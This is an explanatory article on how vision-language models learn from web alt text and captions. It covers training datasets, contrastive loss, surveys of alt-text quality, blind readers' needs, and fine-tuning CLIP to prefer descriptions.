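# What vision-language models learn from alt text and web captions written for other purposes

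## How text written for web pages became training labels

A vision-language model is an AI model that learns from images and text together, either to match pictures with texts or to produce text about a picture. Chat assistants that answer questions about photographs rely on such models, as do many image search systems. Developers train them largely on pictures downloaded from the web by the billion, using the text that each page carried for a picture as its training label. In most of the large public datasets, that text comes from the alt attribute, a field in a page's code. The field is meant to hold words that can stand in for the image when a reader cannot see it, usually called alt text. Some people wrote their alt text for blind readers and others wrote it to improve their search ranking, but hardly any were trying to teach a model what a picture shows.

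*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a photograph from the English Wikipedia article on bananas with the two texts that Wikipedia's editors gave it. The alt text is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", and the caption is "Cavendish bananas are the main commercial banana cultivars sold in the world market". A shop that used the same photograph might add a third text to sell the bananas. *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp), an audit of a large training set, shows a real text of this type for another product: "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear".

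Kreiss and colleagues call the first banana text a description, meaning a text that replaces the image for someone who cannot see it. They call the second a caption, meaning a text that adds information for a reader who can see the image. The two are not interchangeable, because the caption omits the shop and the bunches, while the description omits the variety. The product title is meant to sell the fruit and appear in searches for it. Machine-learning papers tend to call all of these texts "captions", and a developer who scraped the photograph from three pages could end up training on all three.

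### The alt attribute and its rules

An author writes alt text inside the tag that places a picture on the page, and sighted visitors rarely see it. A screen reader, software that reads pages aloud or sends them to a braille display, presents the alt text in place of the picture.

*Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), explains that criterion 1.1.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) requires an image to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". That purpose may have little to do with what the image looks like. In one of W3C's examples, two websites use the same picture of the world as a link. Its alt text is "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site. Both are correct, but neither describes the picture.

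The WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, is stricter still. It wants authors to be able to replace every image on a page with its alt text without changing what the page means, and says alt text is "a replacement for the image, not a description of the image". The WHATWG uses "description" more narrowly than Kreiss and colleagues do, to mean text that lists what is in a picture without regard to the page around it. Its example is a page that begins "You are standing in an open field west of a house" and then shows the house. Good alt text continues the story with "The house is white, with a boarded front door." The WHATWG marks "A white house, with a boarded front door" as wrong because the fragment interrupts the prose. A developer who wanted a training label could use either version, and might well prefer the fragment.

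The same standard does not allow captions in the alt attribute. It also specifies that when an image consists of lettering, such as a heading that spells "Earth Day" in flowers, the alt text should repeat the words and not mention the flowers.

The correct alt text is often empty. W3C's *Decorative Images* gives four examples: a border that is part of the page design, a drawing of a crocus bulb beside a link that has its own text, a photograph of a sleeping dog that the neighbouring text describes, and a picture used only for atmosphere. The author writes `alt=""`, and the screen reader skips the image. A separate W3C guidance page, *Decorative images*, warns that if the attribute is omitted, some screen readers announce the file name instead. Whether the alt text should be empty can also depend on context. The WHATWG allows an empty value for a president's portrait in a news story, but recommends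 "The President is sad" if her expression changes how a reader would interpret the article.

Someone building a training dataset from alt text can use only the images that have words attached. The image of the sleeping dog is therefore excluded if its author followed the rules and left the alt text empty, but it remains a candidate if the author typed a placeholder or left a file name in the field, both of which W3C lists as failures.

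Search engines also use alt text. Google tells website owners that it is the most important attribute for giving Google information about an image, and combines it with computer vision and the rest of the page to identify the image's subject. For a photograph of a puppy, Google recommends "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch". Its bad example starts with "puppy dog baby dog pup pups puppies doggies" and goes on to advertise dog food, and Google warns that such strings can make a site look like spam. This advice is close to what an accessibility adviser might say, but site owners still gain from including any word that a customer might search for. Buschek and Thorp conclude that alt text most often reflects what site owners "want algorithms to see", though they support this with examples rather than a count.

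### From paid annotation to scraped text

Paid workers wrote the text for the standard image-captioning datasets of the early 2010s. For one of the best known, *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) showed Flickr photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without unimportant details, proper names for people, or guesses about past or future events. The results are descriptions in the sense above, although the dataset is called captions. The writers and trainers had the same purpose, because the trainers wrote the instructions. The drawback was scale, because each text took a worker's time and cost money. The project had gathered about a million texts by 2015 (the paper's stated total is 1,026,459, but its component counts add up to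 1,036,459).

Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, used text from alt attributes to collect more than ten times as many captioned images as MS-COCO. Sharma and Soricut (2018), who announced the dataset on Google's AI blog, report that filtering reduced over 5 billion candidate images to a little over 3 million, a rejection rate of 99.94%. Their software also rewrote the remaining captions, changing "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" to "actor on the red carpet", for example. They reasoned that a model can hardly infer a name from pixels while it is also learning to write sentences. One use they had in mind was automatic alt text for the many images that have none, so human alt text was a sensible source of training labels.

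Other researchers then used the dataset for pretraining, the broad first stage of training that comes before any particular task. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) called this use "arguably beyond its original purpose" and built a larger dataset specifically for it. They loosened the filters on images and text, kept place names and dates, and masked only people's names. Two annotators rated 100 of the new pairs, and 76.6% of the texts fitted their image well, compared with 90.3% reported for the 2018 dataset. The team presents the 76.6% figure, which comes from a small sample, as a rough estimate. They had expected the looser filters to lower precision somewhat, and accepted that in exchange for rarer concepts such as mangosteen and sumo.

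Also in 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, the model that made it normal to train on web labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 15 million of the 100 million photographs in an existing Flickr collection had a title or description in natural English. Many of the rest had a file name for a title, or camera exposure settings for a description. So the team built its own set of 400 million image-text pairs. It drew up 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases common in English Wikipedia, searched for pairs whose text contained one of them, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The paper describes the sources only as "publicly available", so it is only a reasonable guess that CLIP learned from alt text.

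Jia, Yang and colleagues at Google trained a similar model, ALIGN, on 1.8 billion images with raw English alt text, a source they stated explicitly in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021). They dropped any alt text shared by more than ten images (such as "1920x1080"), along with texts that contained very rare words or word pairs and texts shorter than three words or longer than twenty. They also removed pornography, small or very elongated images, images with more than 1,000 alt texts, and near-copies of test images. They skipped most of the heavier cleaning used for Conceptual Captions. A random sample in the paper includes "motorcycle front wheel" but also "file london barge race 2 jpg", the kind of file-name text that W3C counts as a failure.

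Neither company published its dataset. LAION, a German non-profit, set out to build a public one from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) gathered some 50 billion images with alt text and kept about a tenth of them, the pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as similar enough. They mention both screen readers and search engines when explaining alt text, so they knew it had two audiences. Among the pairs where software could detect no clear language, they noticed product tags and keywords for search engine optimisation. They advised against using the data in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models.

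Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) began *DataComp* by collecting every non-empty alt text in Common Crawl from 2014 to 2022, which gave them about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download 40 billion, obtained 16.8 billion, and released a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, called CommonPool, after removing unsafe material and copies of test images. DataComp is a contest in which the training recipe stays fixed and entrants compete on which pairs to train on. A CLIP model trained on the organisers' best selection, 1.4 billion pairs, named the object in 79.2% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard recognition test. OpenAI's model of the same design and training compute scored 75.5%. The two models also shared a training procedure, so the gap comes from the choice of data, both images and texts.

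| Dataset | Year | Size | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions | 2015 | About 1 million texts for 164,000 images | Sentences by paid workers, to instructions |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million pairs | Alt text, heavily filtered, names replaced |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12.4 million pairs | Alt text, looser filters, people's names masked |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million pairs | Text matching 500,000 queries, sources undisclosed |
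| ALIGN's training set | 2021 | 1.8 billion pairs | English alt text, lightly filtered |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion in English | Alt text that CLIP scored as similar to the image |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | Non-empty alt text after safety checks |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion pairs | A filtered selection from CommonPool |

### Two ways of training on the pairs

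Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict a picture's text from the picture. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occurred but not their order. They attributed this to the wide variety of "descriptions, comments, and related text" that people put beside images, which makes the exact words very hard to guess. Training the simpler model to match pictures with their texts, instead of predicting words, made learning another four times more efficient. The mixed purposes of web text therefore influenced the choice of training method.

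The matching method is contrastive training. The developer feeds the model a batch of pairs, and the model has to work out which text belongs to which image. One encoder turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and a second encoder does the same for each text. Training then pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes all the others apart. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The one that Jia and colleagues use can be written in two steps:

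$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{e^{s_{k1}/\tau} + e^{s_{k2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{kN}/\tau}}, \qquad L = \frac{-\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \dots - \log p_N}{N}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $s_{km}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image $k$ and text $m$. This similarity reaches 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and $s_{kk}$ is the similarity of image $k$ to its own text. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns during training, and a smaller $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. A second loss compares each text with all the images, and ALIGN's training minimises the sum of the two losses.

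The fraction $p_k$ is the share of image $k$'s total score that comes from its own text. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, an image has similarity 0.3 with its own text and 0.1 with the other, and $\tau$ is 0.07, CLIP's initial value in training. The share is then about 0.95, and the image's term in the average is about 0.06. If both similarities were 0.3, the share would be one half and the term would be 0.69. Real batches are far larger. CLIP's has 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong texts.

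The formula doesn't measure whether the text describes the image. Any of the three banana texts will lower the loss if the model can tell it apart from the other texts in the batch.

Generative training keeps the original idea of predicting the text. The model receives the image and produces the accompanying text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to each token the human author wrote. Every token counts toward the loss, including the "1kg" and the "Delivery" in a product title. Changpinyo and colleagues trained models both ways on their image-text pairs from the web, and many later systems combine the two methods.

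Web labels are one of several sources of training data for an assistant of 2026. A common recipe joins an image encoder to a language model, trains the two on image-text data, and then trains them further on worked questions and answers, human judgements of the model's replies, and tasks with checkable results. Later stages can correct habits learned in earlier ones. How much the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026 still depend on web labels is mostly unknown outside the companies that make them. Open-weight models are better documented. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, processes images with an encoder called SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that Google trained on web images and their alt text. Findings about CLIP and LAION-5B bear directly on components like SigLIP, but they are only indirect evidence about a finished closed assistant.

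### When the label is the wrong target

The author of a web page had one purpose and the developer of the model has another, so what does the model learn?

Training pushes a model towards the best possible fit to its data. A generative model that perfectly fit web labels would produce each text as often as web authors put it beside a given kind of image. A contrastive model that fit them perfectly would score a text by how much more likely it is to appear beside a given image than beside a random one. Developers usually want something else, such as an accurate description of the image. A misspecified target is a training signal whose best possible fit differs from what developers or users want the model to do.

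Misspecification is different from noise, although papers on web data often use "noisy" for both. One image in ALIGN's random sample has the accidental text "thumbnail for version as of 21". Jia and colleagues argue that the scale of their dataset makes up for its noise, and their results support them: ALIGN named the object in 76.4% of ImageNet's photographs without training on any of them. With enough data, such accidents tend to average out. But the author who wrote "International Travel" for a picture of the world did what W3C recommends. If authors regularly write that way, a model trained on a bigger dataset will only learn their habit more thoroughly. A test of whether the model can name the main object may not reveal the habit.

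Researchers differ on how closely alt text matches what models are meant to learn. Kreiss and colleagues class Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M as description datasets because alt text exists mainly to replace images, which implies that a model trained on it has roughly the right target. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) are more doubtful. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, they hold that text-image pairs from the web "often have poorly specified relationships", because authors may stray considerably from the guidelines. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how closely the alt text people write follows its intended purpose.

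## What alt text on the web contains

Two organisations regularly survey alt text by running software over the code of web pages. WebAIM, which works on web accessibility, has tested the home pages of a million leading websites every year since 2019. HTTP Archive crawls about 17 million sites a month, covering both home pages and inner pages. Their software can check whether an image has alt text, how long the text is and whether it looks like a file name, but not whether it is a fair substitute for the image.

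### Missing, empty and very short

In HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), 13–14% of images had no alt attribute, 30% had an empty one, and the other 56% or so had some text. About 20% of all images had alt text of ten characters or fewer, too short for "bunch of bananas", and another 17% had 11 to 20 characters. At 49 characters, the description that Wikipedia's editors gave their banana photograph is long for the web. About 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because an authoring tool had inserted the file name.

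Empty alt text is correct for a decorative image, but surveys like WebAIM's (2019) can't count how many images are decorative. WebAIM found that 4.5 million images, 12.2% of its sample, had empty alt text and were not links. It thought many of them probably needed text.

WebAIM (2025) found no alt text on 18.5% of home-page images, not counting those with an empty value. Of the images with alt text, 11% had text that WebAIM classed as questionable or repetitive, including filler such as "image", "graphic" or "blank", file names, and text identical to adjacent words or to a neighbouring image's alt text. WebAIM concludes that nearly one third of images have missing, questionable or repetitive alt text. It seems to have added 18.5% and 11%, although the second figure is a share of a smaller group. The combined share is at most about 27.5%.

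Whether an image has alt text evidently depends a great deal on which site it is on. In the 2025 survey, 55.5% of home pages had at least one image without alt text. Counting pages makes the problem look worse than counting images, because one such image is enough for a page to be counted. The affected pages had about 20 of these images each. The average page had 58.6 images, so if the ones without alt text were spread at random, almost every page would have had at least one. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) shows the same unevenness for empty alt attributes. On the median mobile page, 15% of images had an empty alt attribute, but on a tenth of pages at least 90% did.

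The table compares WebAIM's 2025 figures with those from its 2019 survey, its 2022 edition and WebAIM (2024). Both columns show shares of images, not pages.

| Year | Images with no alt text | Questionable or repetitive text, among images with alt text |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| 2022 | 23.2% | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| 2025 | 18.5% | 11% |

Missing alt text has become much less common, while the share of poor alt text has gone up and down. The 2026 edition of the WebAIM Million report showed little change. According to Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, 53.1% of pages had at least one image without alt text, and 10.8% of alt texts were questionable or repetitive. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that the share of images without alt text fell slightly, but their number grew because the average page now had more images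 (66.6).

HTTP Archive describes a shift from missing alt attributes to blank ones, which may account for part of the improvement but gives dataset builders no text to collect. The big public training sets also come from an older web than the latest surveys cover. DataComp's pool, for example, stops at 2022, so the first two rows of the table are a better guide to its raw material than the last.

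The surveys reliably show how much text there is to scrape, but about its fit with the pictures they show only that some of it, such as file names and the word "image", is nearly useless. Their figures are therefore not error rates for training labels. If a photograph has the heading "Dalmatian puppies" and the same words as its alt text, WebAIM counts a fault because a screen-reader user has to hear them twice, but a model trained on that pair gets an accurate label. Conversely, W3C's "International Travel" for a picture of the world doesn't describe what the picture shows, but it would pass an automated check because it is present and is neither filler nor a file name.

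### What platforms put in the field

The public dataset LAION-5B shows which sites supplied the text that developers trained on. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million image-text pairs from Pinterest, where people collect and share pictures. Another 140 million came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint presentations.

On each site, alt text comes about differently. Pinterest generated the captions on its pages from alt text, so its users learned to write the alt text before they "pinned" an image. Shop owners on Shopify, by Buschek and Thorp's account, write it with their Google ranking in mind. SlidePlayer seems to fill the field automatically with the words on each slide, so the label of a slide about photosynthesis would be the slide's own text. (Such pairs also do well under the similarity filter that LAION used,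 which is one reason why the site is so prominent in the dataset.)

Buschek and Thorp's conclusion that site owners most often write alt text for algorithms rests largely on these three sites. They also infer that LAION-5B contains less about how people see the world than about how search engines do. The domain counts are solid, but the inference about motives is much weaker, and their own examples only partly support it. The Pinterest captions were for human readers, who saw them on the page. No one wrote the SlidePlayer text as alt text. Only the Shopify text fits the claim well, and it makes up 38% of the pairs from these three sites. The three sites together supplied about 6% of LAION-5B. To support "most often", someone would have to sample the other 94% and find out why people wrote that text.

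Buschek and Thorp also say that under 40% of web images have alt text, but they give no source. That figure is hard to reconcile with HTTP Archive's 2025 crawl, in which about 86% of images had an alt attribute and about 56% had text in it. It resembles a 2006 result from Bigham and colleagues, who found alt text on fewer than 40% of the significant images on 500 high-traffic sites.

Search probably matters to many of the people who write alt text. HTTP Archive notes that alt text helps search engines index images, and Google tells site owners the same. *Image Synthesis Has an SEO Problem*, a post on Metaphysic's company blog, describes a widespread belief that alt text, file names and captions can raise a site's search ranking. The post links this to Google's removal of the button in image search that opened a picture directly. People then had to visit the site that hosted the picture, and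 the search optimisation industry began to focus more on the text around images.

WebAIM's 2025 survey provides weak evidence that Shopify shop owners don't write alt text mainly for blind customers. The 28,181 Shopify home pages in the survey had an average of 69.6 detected accessibility errors of all kinds, compared with 51 across the whole sample. Owners who wrote alt text mainly for blind customers would presumably have fixed other barriers too. But many of those errors may come from Shopify's designs or from added software, over which a shop owner has limited control.

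Alt text written to attract search traffic may still be a reasonable label. "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" identifies the heart-shaped sunglasses in the picture, along with a brand name that a vision-language model may not be able to connect with anything visible. A seller who wants customers to find a product has to name it, but has little reason to mention anything else in the photograph, such as a person wearing the sunglasses or a beach in the background.

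*It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (Gleason, Carrington and colleagues, 2019) traces alt text to the HTML standard of 1995, where it was meant for people whose browsers could not show images or who preferred not to load them. The standard did not mention visually impaired users as an audience until late 1997.

The audit's examples and HTTP Archive's file names also suggest that publishing tools often fill in alt text automatically, without anyone writing it for blind readers or search engines. The tools use whatever text is available, such as a file name, the words on a slide or the caption under the picture. Some now offer AI-written suggestions instead. A model trained on alt text therefore learns partly from text that software inserted by default.

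### Where people have to write it themselves

Wikipedia differs from online shops in that its volunteer editors have no products to sell. Kreiss and colleagues, who made the *Concadia* dataset, sampled 10,000 articles from the English edition and estimated that about 91% of images had a caption but only 6% had alt text. Some of the alt text was just the words "alt text" or "Image". They also had to discard alt texts from their dataset that consisted of a file name or an instruction to "refer to caption". They suggest that editors neglect alt text partly because most people never see it.

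Most images on Wikipedia also lack alt text in most other languages. *Characterizing Image Accessibility on Wikipedia across Languages* (Kreiss, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) examined an August 2020 snapshot of Wikipedia in 108 languages. On average, about 10% of the images in a language had alt text. English had 11%, German 20% and French 25%, while Spanish had remarkably little for such a large edition. The English figure is higher than the earlier 6%, perhaps in part because the snapshot included only images with at least one associated text. In a few editions, including Venetian, Chechen and Uzbek, most images had alt text.

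High coverage did not always mean that editors had described their images. In most languages, about 80% of alt texts were unique, as expected if each described a particular picture. In German and French, only about 65% were. The German duplicates seem to come from image galleries, where Wikipedia's template software copies the caption into the alt attribute. In Chechen, fewer than 10% of alt texts were unique, so most of that edition's high coverage must come from repeated texts.

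The German galleries matter for training because software copies their captions into the alt attribute. A reader who sees "Cavendish bananas are the main commercial banana cultivars" under a photograph knows that it is a caption, but a scraper that finds the same sentence in the alt attribute can't tell it from text written to replace the image. A dataset of alt text can therefore contain captions as well as descriptions, even when it comes from a site that keeps separate fields for the two.

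The 2023 study also tried to measure quality. A hundred sighted participants each rated four alt texts from a set of 30, seeing each one in its Wikipedia context. They consistently rated only two of the 30 as good, and about half had an average rating below 3 out of 5. Longer texts tended to get higher ratings, but the researchers found no minimum length that a good text needed, and participants did not always mind when a text repeated the article. Thirty texts are too few to estimate how much of Wikipedia's alt text is useful, but the experiment suggests that a simple rule, such as a minimum word count, would be a poor way to separate good alt text from bad.

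Even carefully edited pages often lack alt text. Kreiss and colleagues estimate that over 40% of English Wikipedia's "Featured" articles, which the community has judged to be its best, have no alt text on any image.

Alt text was even rarer on Twitter in the first years after it introduced image descriptions in 2016, as an option that users had to turn on in their settings. Gleason and colleagues collected 1.09 million tweets with images over five days in June 2018, and 1,144 of them (0.1%) had a description. Descriptions were also rare on accounts with professional staff. Of the 50 most-followed accounts, only three had ever added one: Bill Gates, BBC Breaking News and Twitter itself, which had done so for 5 of its 44 image tweets since it launched the feature. Of 577 accounts linked to members of the US Congress, 42 had used it.

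Tweets with photographs had descriptions more often in the timelines of 94 blind users, presumably because these users followed people who knew about the description feature, but the average was still only 4.6%.

These numbers date from when Twitter hid the feature behind a setting, so they don't reflect social media today. Even people who had turned the feature on described only about half of their images. Their reasons for leaving out descriptions are more likely to still apply. Gleason and colleagues interviewed 20 users who had written descriptions, who said they forgot, lacked the time or did not know what to include.

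The descriptions people did write were mostly good. Gleason and colleagues rated a sample of English ones on a four-point scale from "Irrelevant" to "Great description", and judged 83.4% of those written by humans to be of high quality. The sample came from people who had deliberately switched on an accessibility feature, which probably explains much of the difference from Wikipedia, though the two studies also used different scales and raters. These users would be close to ideal for a developer who wanted labels written for someone who couldn't see the picture, but there were hardly any of them.

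A developer could not have used the tweets themselves as image descriptions either. Gleason and colleagues cite an earlier study of tweets from 2015, in which only 11.2% would have served as good descriptions of the attached images. People who post a picture usually assume that their followers can see it, and write about something else.

Some users of Bluesky, a newer social network, also use alt text to sort pictures for people who can see them. Digital Seams' *Image descriptions on Bluesky*, which gathered about 2.85 million posts with images in July 2025, warns that the data include many highly detailed descriptions of sexual images. One Bluesky user explained these by saying that tastes in such material vary widely and that proper classification helps everyone. The descriptions may well help blind readers too.

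Alt text was much less common on Wikipedia and 2018 Twitter than in HTTP Archive's crawl, where 56% of images had text. This gap could support Buschek and Thorp's argument that few people write alt text where it brings no customers. Automation could also explain it, because Wikipedia's editors and Twitter's users mostly had to type each text by hand, while many other sites run on software that fills in the field for them. Money and automation probably both contribute, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

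### The images a scraper never collects

A scraper has to skip every image without words, so the images it collects differ as a group from those on the web as a whole (a selection effect). If a scraper went through 1,000 images from the English Wikipedia in 2020, 1,000 from Twitter in 2018 and 1,000 from HTTP Archive's 2025 crawl, at the rates above it would collect about 60 pairs from Wikipedia, one from Twitter and 560 from the general crawl. The general crawl would supply 90% of the labels with only a third of the images, even before any filtering.

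Missing alt text is also concentrated on particular sites, so a scraper loses most or all of the pictures on some sites and keeps nearly everything on others, rather than losing a random fifth or third of the web's images. A shop that labels its whole catalogue will have every product in the dataset, while a local club whose volunteer never learned about alt text may be missing altogether, however good its photographs are.

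It is harder to tell how much the labelled images differ in content from the unlabelled ones. WebAIM and HTTP Archive record whether an image has alt text but not what it shows, so their data can't be used to check whether, say, products are more common among labelled images than on the web as a whole. The Shopify count makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Collecting more pages would not remove such a bias, because images without alt text would still be excluded. Filtering can't remove it either, because it only selects among images that already have alt text, as it did in DataComp.

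## Descriptions, captions and what blind readers need

Kreiss and colleagues built *Concadia*, the source of the banana example, to measure how far descriptions and captions differ. The dataset holds 96,918 images from 41,143 English Wikipedia articles, along with each image's alt text, its caption and the paragraph that follows it.

### One picture, two texts

Descriptions and captions differ in whether the writer assumes the reader can see the picture. Wording alone doesn't distinguish them, because a description of a news photograph may have to name the politicians in it, just as a caption would.

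Wikipedia's editors write descriptions and captions quite differently. One photograph in an article about a volcano has the caption "Taapaca rises above Putre" and the alt text "A town within a valley, with two snow-covered summits rising above". Across the dataset, descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, and their typical word pairs are "white shirt" and "dark hair". Captions contain more proper nouns ("San Francisco", "Tour de France"), which make up over 26% of their words, compared with over 15% in descriptions. A simple classifier, given only the text, correctly identified which kind it was 79.3% of the time.

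Kreiss and colleagues also trained small models to write descriptions and captions from images. All of the models came closer to the human wording for descriptions than for captions. To test whether the smaller vocabulary of descriptions explained this gap, the team retrained one model on images paired with the wrong texts. The gap almost disappeared, which means that most of it came from the closer link between descriptions and images. Giving the models the article's next paragraph improved their results on both kinds of text, and the strongest model then did better on captions than on descriptions. This suggests that much of what a caption conveys comes from the article rather than the image.

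The team then registered its predictions and ran an experiment. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw 32 images, each with one text beside it. They rated how useful the text would be in helping someone imagine the picture, and how much they had learned from the text that the picture couldn't tell them. Descriptions scored higher on the first question and captions on the second, so which text is "better" depends on the question. The same was true of texts written by the team's weakest model, so even a poor model had learned the difference from its training labels.

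The paper reports analysing 277 participants, but its appendix lists 177 exclusions from 421 recruits. That leaves 244, which also fits the number of ratings reported. The discrepancy hardly affects the result. A more serious limit is that every participant could see the image, so the experiment measured how sighted people judge a substitute for a picture and did not test how well the substitute works for someone who needs it.

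### What blind readers ask for

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source. Participants opened websites and apps on their phones and talked about the images they found there. On news sites, none of the descriptions they found included what they needed to know about the picture, and some were just ".jpeg" or a long file name. The table gives examples of what they wanted instead.

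| Where the image appears | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| News sites | Why the editors chose the picture, who is in it, what is happening |
| Social media | Who is in it, their expressions, what they are doing |
| Online shops | Colour, material, cut and fit of clothes, logos, damage to used goods |
| Employers' sites | Facial expressions, dress, what the workplace is like |
| Dating sites | Hair, build, tattoos, the setting as a clue to someone's interests |
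| Office documents and e-publications | Whether the picture matters at all, then whatever the document is about |

A few requests came up for every source: any words printed in the image, the people present and the names of objects. Others, such as tattoos on dating sites, came up for only one. The researchers recorded a request if even one participant made it, and none of the 28 had ever used a dating site, so these findings show the range of what people want, not how common each wish is. Participants disagreed about length. One wanted nearly every detail and would "rather be on sensory overload", while another no longer had time to hear that a bird was flying over the people.

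What blind readers need from a description depends on their goal as well as the website. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (2021), Stangl, Verma and colleagues studied scenarios that each combined a source with a reason for looking, such as browsing a shopping site for a gift. People wanted some details in every scenario, including who was in the picture, their facial expressions and the type of place, but they wanted hair colour only in some. The researchers hoped to use the details wanted in every scenario to define a minimum viable description.

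Muehlbradt and Kane (2022), in *What's in an ALT Tag?*, give the example of a family eating dinner. On a food blog, readers would probably want to hear about the food, and on social media about the family. To see how people make such choices, they brought together six pairs, each made up of a blind person and a sighted friend, spouse or roommate, and asked them to write texts for up to 15 photographs. Each set of photographs came with a purpose, such as a clothing catalogue or an album of a friend's trip to Ireland. The pairs wrote 72 texts, which averaged about 45 words. (The alt texts in *Concadia* average 14.5.)

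The sighted partner usually began by describing the photograph aloud, and the blind partner then asked about whatever was missing. Over a third of the 198 questions concerned attributes such as colour, size or shape, and 18% concerned the composition, for example whether the photograph was a close-up. When the researchers asked the pairs to halve their texts, the pairs tended to cut hats and handbags from the descriptions of catalogue photographs. In the descriptions of travel photographs, they kept what people were doing and cut the landscape.

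Another fifth of the questions were about beauty or emotion ("Is it a happy picture?"). This seems to conflict with the 2021 interviews, in which people seldom wanted subjective details, according to *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). The difference may be that Muehlbradt and Kane's participants were asking someone whose tastes they knew, whereas alt text usually comes from a stranger. People in the 2020 interviews were also more willing to ask for an opinion on someone's looks if they knew the person giving it.

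These studies are all small and mostly record what people say they want. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, collected ratings instead. They placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and asked crowd workers to write descriptions to fit each article. One image shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. An accurate description of the gazebo's dome-like roof suits the article on gazebos but is of little use in the one on sculpture.

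Sixteen blind and low-vision people then read the articles and rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings for each. Both a description's relevance to the article and how easily it let participants imagine the image predicted their overall ratings, and the two mattered about equally (the standardised coefficients were 0.44 for relevance and 0.42 for imaginability). Blind participants also tended to prefer longer descriptions, while sighted participants did not. Yet popular guidelines often recommend brevity, and sighted people write most alt text.

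Later work extends the point to charts and scientific figures. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025), which covers charts that show how sets overlap, concludes that no one description will cover all cases. For scientific figures, *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) recommends giving the meaning of symbols as well as their shape, and letting readers move between levels of detail, which a single string in an alt attribute can't do.

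The best text for a picture depends on the page it appears on and on who is reading it, but a training pair includes neither the page nor the reader.

### What a CLIP score measures

Developers often grade a text by its CLIP score, the cosine similarity between a CLIP model's embeddings of the text and an image. Negative values are set to zero, and the score is sometimes multiplied by a constant. Because it needs no human-written text for comparison, it is practical to use on millions of pairs.

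The gazebo study tested whether this score agrees with blind readers. The score was good at detecting whether a text belonged to an image, and its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the images. But for descriptions paired with the right image, its correlation with blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings was only 0.075, which is indistinguishable from zero with 68 descriptions.

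In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models to score the description and the caption of each image in *Concadia*. The description scored higher in 49.4% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

Contrastive training does not push a model to treat descriptions and captions differently, because either kind of text can identify its image. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix in *Concadia*, the caption gives his name, the venue and the date, while the description says it is a black and white photograph of him playing an electric guitar. Both match the right picture, and the name may be the most useful clue for a model that recognises Hendrix.

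The similarity score doesn't reflect the difference, but such a model may still be able to capture it. The classifier's 79.3% shows that much of the difference is visible in the words alone.

### Teaching CLIP to prefer descriptions

Zur and colleagues tried to change that by fine-tuning the model, that is, by training it further on a narrower task. For each image they took the model's score for the description, $s_d$, and its score for the caption, $s_c$, and minimised

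$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_d}}{e^{s_d} + e^{s_c}}$$

This loss has the same form as the contrastive loss, except that the wrong answer is the image's own caption instead of a text from another image. It shrinks as the description's score rises relative to the caption's.

Adjusting all of the model's weights badly damaged its ability to recognise objects. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories of small images, its score fell from 61.5% to an average of 30.9% and varied widely between runs. The team therefore also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. With LoRA, the model preferred the description in roughly 90% of cases. Its CIFAR-100 score fell to 55.6%, and it lost about 10 points on ImageNet and on a test of food photographs. Part of that loss came from how the researchers chose which version of each model to report. Their formula put 90%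 of the weight on preferring descriptions and 10% on recognition.

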